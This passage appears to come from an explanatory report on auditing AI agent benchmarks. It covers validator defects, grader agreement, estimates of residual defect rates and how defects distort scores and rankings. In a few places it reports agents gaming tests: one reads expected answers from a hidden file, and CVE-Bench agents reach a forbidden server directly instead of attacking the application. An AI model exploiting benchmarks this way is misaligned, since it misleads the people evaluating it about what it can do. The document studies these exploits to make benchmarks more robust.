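The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so two complete solutions for all 108 tasks would take roughly 350 hours if the average is close to the median. ScaleWoB's tasks are much shorter, so having a second reader check every pass is more practical there.

Language models can help review passing attempts. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used them to judge 3,810 passes, mostly at programming and other technical work. A pass counts as legitimate unless a model finds evidence against it, and a second model then argues the opposite case. The paper separates attempts in which the agent deliberately exploited the benchmark from those that passed only because the validator was too weak. An agent that types "Li WeiTestUser"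 has made an honest mistake, and the remedy is a better check. If an agent reads the expected answer from a hidden file, the builders have to block all access to the answer. Luo and colleagues found that blocking only the route the agent had used could leave the same information available elsewhere, so they also run new attempts after each repair.

For programming tasks, *TestJack* (2026) uses an auditing agent that treats a pass as a "starting hypothesis, never a conclusion". The agent looks for code that the official tests never run, then writes new tests that expose any defect it finds. Another agent compares those tests with the instruction and decides which to keep. The kept tests make the validator stricter, including for later attempts, and a person can check a failing test more easily than a model's opinion.

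The pattern of passes can also point to a defect. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for agents that succeed only on the hard tasks, since a shortcut could explain it. In CVE-Bench, a hand-built cybersecurity benchmark, agents kept passing tasks that required making a web application contact a forbidden server, because they could reach that server directly without attacking the application. Closing this route lowered their success rates by 10%.

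### Comparing two graders

Builders who don't want to read every pass can add a second grader and read only the runs on which the two graders disagree. *WebHarbor* applies the same idea to filter its test set, keeping only tasks on which a scripted validator and an AI judge mostly agree. This filter and a limit of two test tasks per website reduced 1,230 candidates to 306. The filter should remove many tasks with faulty validators, including some that produce false passes.

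On the final test set, the graders agreed on 87.0–99.6% of attempts, depending on the agent. This agreement, which *WebHarbor* presents as support for the set's reliability, is partly a result of how the tasks were selected. The builders had already removed tasks on which the graders often disagreed, and four of the models compared had also taken part in that filtering. For the four small web agents, which had not taken part, agreement was 87.0–94.9%.

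Raw agreement also looks better than it is when nearly every attempt passes. With one of the two programs used to run agents, GPT-6-Astra passed 83.0% of tasks according to the scripts and 95.7% according to the judge, and the graders agreed on 88.1% of attempts. Two unrelated graders with those pass rates would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version of the agreement measure used for triage, is therefore only about

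$$\frac{0.881 - 0.802}{1 - 0.802} \approx 0.40$$

The same calculation gives about 0.72–0.85 for the four small agents, so the graders are least informative about the strongest agent, which has the most passes.

The judge gave every agent a higher pass rate than the scripts did. In the GPT-6-Astra example, nearly all the disagreements must be attempts that the judge passed and the script failed. Either the judge overlooked mistakes or the scripts rejected good solutions, and the percentages can't show which. There are only about 36 such attempts, so a person could read them all.

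*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between a language model and scripted validators to repair the validators. The system generates 1,000 tasks for 33 existing desktop applications. For each application, a strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy trial tasks, and the system saves the final state of each attempt. The language model and the validator then judge every requirement separately. When they disagree, the system decides whether the validator is at fault. If it is, the system repairs the validator and reruns it on the same saved state, until the two agree or the system reaches a limit. The system can't change the task, the expected outcome or the saved state.

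Unlike ScaleWoB's loop, this one examines passes as well as failures. If the language model had flagged "Li WeiTestUser" as the wrong name, the disagreement would have led to a repair. Rerunning the validator on a saved state also rules out the chance that a different attempt went better. But a strong agent usually does easy tasks correctly, so most of the saved states are good solutions, which are better for exposing validators that are too strict than ones that are too lenient. Adding near-miss states to the trial set would help expose the lenient ones.

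The repair loop uses a language model's verdict to correct the scripted validators, even though Wei and colleagues report that these validators match human judgments more closely than a language model does, especially when success depends on details that screenshots don't show. The step that decides which grader is wrong therefore has to keep the loop from making a good validator worse.

Neither system can detect a mistake that both graders make. In *WebHarbor*, the same reviewers write the scripts and the criteria for the AI judge. If a reviewer forgets that the address must be new, both graders will pass an old one. If 20 of 100 attempts have this fault and the other 80 are correct, the graders could agree on all 100 and be wrong about 20.

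Human graders make such mistakes too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts that people had already labelled and found eight false passes. In one of them, the task was to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot. The agent opened one whose picture showed a mobile screenshot, and the original annotators accepted it.

A program that passes one set of tests and fails a stricter one isn't necessarily wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines 2,821 such programs. At first, 69% of them seemed to be wrong, but the share fell to 60% and then to 48% as the researchers refined their criteria. In the other cases, the stricter tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, expected a different convention or ran into resource limits. Repeated failures on the stricter tests didn't show whether the code or the test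 was wrong, because five runs of a model that all follow the same wrong convention fail in the same way as five correct runs facing a broken test.

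## Defects that remain after manual verification and their effect on scores

People checked all 63 of ScaleWoB's apps and all 120 of its tasks by hand before the release. Liu, Ye and colleagues don't report how many defects this check found or estimate the residual defect rate, the share of released tasks that still contain a defect. The closest evidence in their paper is how well people did on the tasks and how the agents ranked on real apps.

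### What the human scores show

People passed an average of 92.08% of the tasks over two rounds. The failures on the other 8% or so include human mistakes and possibly defects, such as a wrong expected total.

The rates of slips and of defects could each be higher than 8%, because when a lenient validator passes a person who made a slip, neither the slip nor the validator's defect shows up in the score.

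The results do limit one kind of defect. A task that nobody can pass must fail in both rounds, and the published averages and spreads fit only one set of counts:

| | Simple tasks | Long tasks | Calculation tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 54 | 55 | 11 | 120 |
| Passed in one round | 54 | 48 | 9 | 111 |
| Passed in the other round | 51 | 50 | 9 | 110 |

People passed all 54 simple tasks in one of the two rounds. They failed at most five long tasks and two calculation tasks in both rounds, so at most seven of the 120 tasks, or 5.8%, are impossible for a person. The best agent failed about 69 tasks, so impossible tasks explain no more than about a tenth of its failures. The paper's main finding, that the agents it tested were far behind people, therefore holds. But an agent that passed 90% of the tasks would fail only 12, and the same seven could be more than half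 of them.

This limit doesn't cover validators that accept bad work, validators that reject some good solutions but accepted the one a person used, or tasks that work by hand but not with the agents' commands.

The calculation tasks are worth rechecking because people failed two of the 11 in each round. Liu, Ye and colleagues don't report whether they were the same two. Random slips would hit the same two tasks in both rounds only one time in 55, so a repeat would be a reason to recalculate the expected answers, although those two tasks could also just be the hardest.

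Tasks that require a structured answer may also contain defects. They make up 46 of the 120 tasks but account for 13 of the 19 human failures, when an even spread would give about seven. The extra failures may come from people answering incorrectly or from errors in the validator's expected answers.

### The same order on real apps

Liu, Ye and colleagues also tested their five agents on 20 tasks in 17 real apps, such as liking a particular user's latest post on Weibo, and judged the results by hand. The agents finished in the same order as on ScaleWoB. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match one time in 120. Reported scores on AndroidWorld, an established benchmark of Android apps, give a different order. GUI-Owl-1.5 has the highest score of the five there but came last on ScaleWoB.

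ScaleWoB therefore seems to measure something that carries over to real phones. But the comparison is weak evidence about defects. The agents' scores range from 9% to 43%, and most agents are about 10 points from the next in the ranking, so many tasks could be broken without changing the order.

The closest pair is ByteDance's seed-1.8, at 42.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 38.75%. That gap is less than one task out of 20, so the real-app test was unlikely to confirm it. Even on ScaleWoB, the order of the two models changed between rounds. Seed-1.8 passed 57 tasks in one round and 45 in the other, while Gemini passed 46 and 47.

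A more useful test would have the agent attempt each task in both the real app and its generated copy. If the agent can find the cheapest flight in the real Trip app but repeatedly fails the same task in the copy, a reviewer should check the copy for a defect.

### Audits of benchmarks that people had already checked

Later audits of hand-built benchmarks show that careful checks can miss many defects. Before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0, people and language models reviewed its command-line tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat. Buchanan and colleagues later audited all 89 tasks and found that 28 (31%) still needed repair.

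Eight of those 28 tasks had no problem except drift after release. The other 20, or 22% of the benchmark, probably had a defect from the start. The 22% figure is a better comparison for ScaleWoB because ScaleWoB's apps don't depend on a server or live websites.

OSWorld's builders spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before its release in April 2024. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how several organisations reported about 300 issues over the next 15 months. One task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The validator should accept the document whether or not the empty line between them is double-spaced. Another task was to change a code editor's background, which was marked as impossible, but agents found an extension that could do it. Many other issues arose because websites had changed.

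These 300 issues can't be used to calculate a defect rate, because a task can have several issues and the users who reported them weren't checking a sample. They also probably overrepresent false failures, because a company has a reason to investigate when its agent fails a task unfairly but not when it passes unfairly. XLANG Lab adds that most people who find a problem have no motivation to report it.

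SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks about fixing real software bugs, and three experts independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mention, so many correct solutions fail.

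OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4% defect rate doesn't represent the whole benchmark. The overall rate is at least 16.4%, which is what it would be if none of the other 362 tasks had defects.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither figure includes any defects in the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

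The clearest figure comes from BIRD, which is not an agent benchmark. It tests whether a model can turn a question into a database query by comparing the query's result with that of a reference query written by a person. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random BIRD tasks and found errors in 68, or 34%. For example, one question asks for the account numbers of certain clients, but the reference query returns only one account when several qualify. BIRD's team had released a revised version in November 2025 after a manual quality review, but it left 47 of the 68 errors unchanged.

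| Benchmark | Which tasks reviewers examined | Chosen because agents failed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | All 89 | No | 28 defective |
| OSWorld | Whatever users reported | Not directly | About 300 issues |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | Yes | 82 defective |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, after a filter | Partly, since the filter used failed attempts | 200–249 broken |
| BIRD | 200 at random | No | 68 with errors |
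| ELT-Bench | 81 failed tasks | Yes | 67 with a benchmark error |

In the audits that support a defect rate for a whole benchmark, the rate ranges from at least 16% to about 34%. ScaleWoB very likely has some defects left too, but its rate may well be lower, because phone-app tasks are easier to specify than software repairs and the human scores rule out the possibility that a large share of its tasks are impossible.

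### Checking a random sample

The easiest way to estimate what is left is to check some released tasks at random. If a share $d$ of the tasks is defective, the chance that $n$ random tasks include no defect is $(1-d)^n$. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 tasks and finds nothing wrong. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

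If a sample of 40 tasks is clean, the full set could still have a defect rate as high as about 7%. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same limit. Lowering that limit to 2% requires a clean sample of 149 tasks, and lowering it to 1% requires 299.

A small benchmark is slightly easier to check because the sample covers a good part of it. If a sample of 40 of ScaleWoB's 120 tasks had no defects, the upper limit would be seven defective tasks in total. The human scores give the same limit, but only for impossible tasks, while the sample's limit would cover every kind of defect.

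The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every defect in the sample. A reviewer who notices only half of them would have to double the limit, to about 14%. The sample also has to be random. Choosing tasks that agents failed will usually make the estimate too high, and choosing tasks they passed will usually make it too low.

ScaleWoB's builders already inspect random samples of the candidate tasks. If they published the sample sizes and the number of defects found, readers could estimate the defect rate among tasks entering the final check.

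### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who check the same tasks separately can estimate how much they both missed. Suppose Ana finds 12 defects, Ben finds 10, and eight are on both lists. Ben found eight of Ana's 12, so he seems to notice about two-thirds of all defects. If his 10 are two-thirds of the total, there are 15. In general, if the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ defects and share $m$ of them, the estimated total is

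$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

Together they have found 14 different defects, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish there are, by marking one catch and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that Ben is as likely to notice a defect that Ana missed as one that she found. This is false when some defects are more obvious than others. Suppose an app has eight obvious defects that both reviewers always notice, and 16 subtle ones that each notices a quarter of the time. Each reviewer will list about 12 defects, and about nine will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 16, although there are 24. The two lists together cover about 15 defects, so the reviewers would think they had missed about one instead of nine.

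The estimate is therefore usually too low, but it can be too high if the reviewers look for different things. If Ana reads only the validators and Ben only uses the apps, their lists will barely overlap even if together they have found nearly every defect.

Both reviewers also have to start from the full set of tasks. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the AI agents and the engineers both examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. Comparing their lists could show which defects they missed in those tasks, but not defects in the tasks the filter had not flagged.

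### Correcting an automatic checker's count

An automatic checker can cover every task, but it flags some sound tasks and misses some defective ones. If people check a random sample by hand, builders can measure both error rates and correct for them.

SALUS, a checker by Zhou and colleagues, has four language models answer each BIRD question and looks for signs that the reference query is wrong, such as several models agreeing on a different result. It flagged 656 of the 1,534 tasks (42.8%). On the 200 tasks that people had checked, it caught 62 of the 68 errors (91.2%) and wrongly flagged 15 of the 132 correct tasks (11.4%).

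Let $e$ be the true share of tasks with errors, $t$ the share of errors that the checker catches, and $u$ the share of correct tasks that it wrongly flags. The flagged share is then

$$\text{flagged} = t\,e + u\,(1-e)$$

and solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{\text{flagged} - u}{t - u} = \frac{0.428 - 0.114}{0.912 - 0.114} \approx 39\%$$

The 95% confidence interval is 33–45%. Zhou and colleagues estimate 37% (interval 30–43%) for the version that BIRD's team revised in November 2025, so the revision made little measurable difference. They estimate 27% for Spider, a similar benchmark.

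Running the checker on the whole benchmark narrowed the interval only slightly. The 200 hand-checked tasks alone give an estimate of 34%, with an interval of about 27–41%. The corrected figure is still uncertain because it depends on $t$ and $u$, which were both estimated from those 200 tasks.

Another calculation makes better use of the data. In the sample, 62 of the 77 flagged tasks had errors (80.5%), and so did six of the 123 unflagged ones (4.9%). Applying those shares to the whole benchmark gives

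$$0.428 \times 0.805 + 0.572 \times 0.049 \approx 37\%$$

with an interval of roughly 33–42%. This works only if the sample comes from the benchmark in question.

Borrowing a checker's error rates from another benchmark instead of using the sample can make the estimate badly wrong. The Terminal-Bench workflow caught 71.4% of the defective tasks and wrongly flagged 15 of the 61 others, or 24.6%. If it flagged 300 tasks in a new pool of 1,000, the formula would estimate about 115 defective tasks. But if it wrongly flagged only 20% of the sound tasks in that pool, the estimate would be about 195. If it flagged just 200 tasks, the borrowed rates would give a negative number of defects, which would show that they don't apply to that pool.

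### How defects change a score

Suppose every attempt fails on a share $f$ of the tasks because of defects, and every attempt passes on a share $g$ because of other defects. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate on the sound tasks, which represents its true ability. The tasks that always fail add nothing to the score, the tasks that always pass add $g$, and the sound tasks add $(1-f-g)p$. The score is therefore

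$$\text{observed} = (1-f-g)\,p + g$$

Of the agent's failures, the share that happens on tasks nobody could pass is

$$\frac{f}{1-\text{observed}}$$

With $f = 0.10$ and $g = 0.03$, the results are:

| True ability ($p$) | Observed score | Share of failures caused by defects | Change in score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 11% | –1.7 points |
| 30% | 29.1% | 14% | +0.9 points |
| 60% | 55.2% | 22% | +4.8 points |
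| 90% | 81.3% | 53% | +8.7 points |

The last column assumes that the agent does as well on repaired tasks as on the others. At 30%, repairs hardly change the score because the agent would have failed most of the broken tasks anyway and also loses some undeserved passes. At 90%, repairs add almost nine points. Without repairs, a perfect agent would score 90% and seem to have room for improvement.

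Defects can raise a weak agent's score. In this formula, the score is too high whenever $p$ is below $g/(f+g)$, which is 23% in the example.

In practice, few defective tasks fail or pass every time. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have passed some with incomplete work, since the engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A model can also guess or remember a detail that the instruction leaves out. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter from a later version of the software, `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required.

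### Scores before and after correction

Corrected benchmarks provide a check on the formula. On ELT-Bench, the corrections by Zanoli and colleagues raised the agent's score from 22.66% to 32.51%, or from 46 to 66 of the 203 tables. Of the 20 additional tables, 15 needed only the more flexible validator, four needed only the removal of the bad columns, and one needed both changes.

A second agent rose from 41 tables to the same 66, or from 20.20% to 32.51%. If $g$ is zero and the corrected score represents true ability, the formula gives $f$ as one minus the old score divided by the new one, which is 30% for the first agent and 38% for the second. The formula allows only one $f$ per benchmark, so it is too simple here, where the effect of some defects depends on the agent's habits. For example, an agent that writes a growth rate as 4.41 passes, while one that writes 0.0441 fails.

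This correction was also one-sided because the audit covered only failed tasks. The resulting changes could raise scores but were unlikely to lower them. Three engineers checked 15 columns that both the old and new validators had accepted, and agreed with the validators on all of them. But finding no errors in 15 columns is still consistent with an error rate as high as about 18%. The true improvement may be smaller if the original 46 tables include false passes, or larger if the stricter cases in the audit were also unfair.

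Buchanan and colleagues' repairs to Terminal-Bench changed scores in both directions. They ran 19 agents on the old and new versions, and some scores rose by more than 10 points. The best-fitting line through the results is

$$\text{new} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{old}$$

with both scores in percentage points. The slope is slightly above one, as it should be if defects hold strong agents back more. But if all 28 defective tasks had always failed, the formula would predict a slope of about 1.46. It would also predict a line that starts at zero, not at 2.1.

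The results for individual tasks explain most of the difference. Only three of the 28 tasks had a pass rate of zero before the repairs. The average pass rate on the 28 tasks rose from about 35% before the repairs to 48% after. This raised the average over all 89 tasks by about 4.2 points, and five tasks account for 3.4 of those points. One of the five, which requires a program that works in both C and Python, went from a pass rate of 5% to 80%. On tasks like these, the old validator had often rejected valid solutions.

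Pass rates fell on 10 of the repaired tasks. Some of these declines may be due to chance. The largest, from 53% to 37%, occurred because a faulty setup had left a validator without the correct answer to compare against, so before the repair it accepted work that it should have rejected.

The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, did worse on the repaired version. Under the formula, this can happen if the old version had enough false passes. Another reason, according to Buchanan and colleagues, is that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks are hard. Making a hard task possible adds little to the score of an agent that would rarely solve it.

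Decisions about time limits can matter as much as these repairs. Buchanan and colleagues raised a limit only when the reference solution barely fitted within it, and more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version still timed out. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, another program for running agents, but most of that gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. A benchmark can fairly count those timeouts as agent errors only if it is meant to measure speed.

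### Why rankings change less than scores

In the formula, two agents with true abilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ have observed scores that differ by

$$(1-f-g)(p_1-p_2)$$

Defects that affect both agents equally shrink the gap between their scores but never reverse it. With $f = 0.10$ and $g = 0.03$, a true gap of 10 points becomes 8.7. Even if 30% of ScaleWoB's tasks always failed, its five agents would keep their order unless the defects affected some agents more than others, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that few defects remain.

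On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between the old and new versions is 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This is Spearman's coefficient, which for $n$ agents without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that agent $i$ moves. With 19 agents, 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. None moved more than three. The repairs would hardly matter to someone who wants to know which agents are good, but they could change the answer for someone choosing between two neighbours. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own program, gained three places.

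Zhou and colleagues calculate how large a gap has to be before errors in BIRD can't plausibly explain it. Correcting one of the $N = 1{,}534$ tasks changes the gap between two systems by at most $2/N$, when one gains the point and the other loses it. They assume that all 564 tasks with estimated errors have this maximum effect, each in a random direction. The standard deviation of the total change is then

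$$\frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1534} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

and a one-sided 95% test requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 5.1 points. The top system isn't that far ahead of any of the next 20.

This is a worst case, because many corrections would change both scores in the same way or change neither. The top system may therefore really be better than most of those 20. However, Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Jin and colleagues in which corrections to two similar benchmarks moved systems by up to nine places in the rankings.

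In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish their audit results and add a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks. The two scores can differ widely. In February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. On the 418 tasks that remain after removing the 82 flawed ones, that model would have scored about 97% if it had passed none of the flawed tasks, and about 89% if it had passed 31 of them.

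The cleaner subset can be biased too. OpenAI looked for flaws only among tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so removing the flawed ones eliminates many false failures but leaves most false passes. To make the score on this subset fair, the auditors would also have to check a random sample of the tasks that agents passed.
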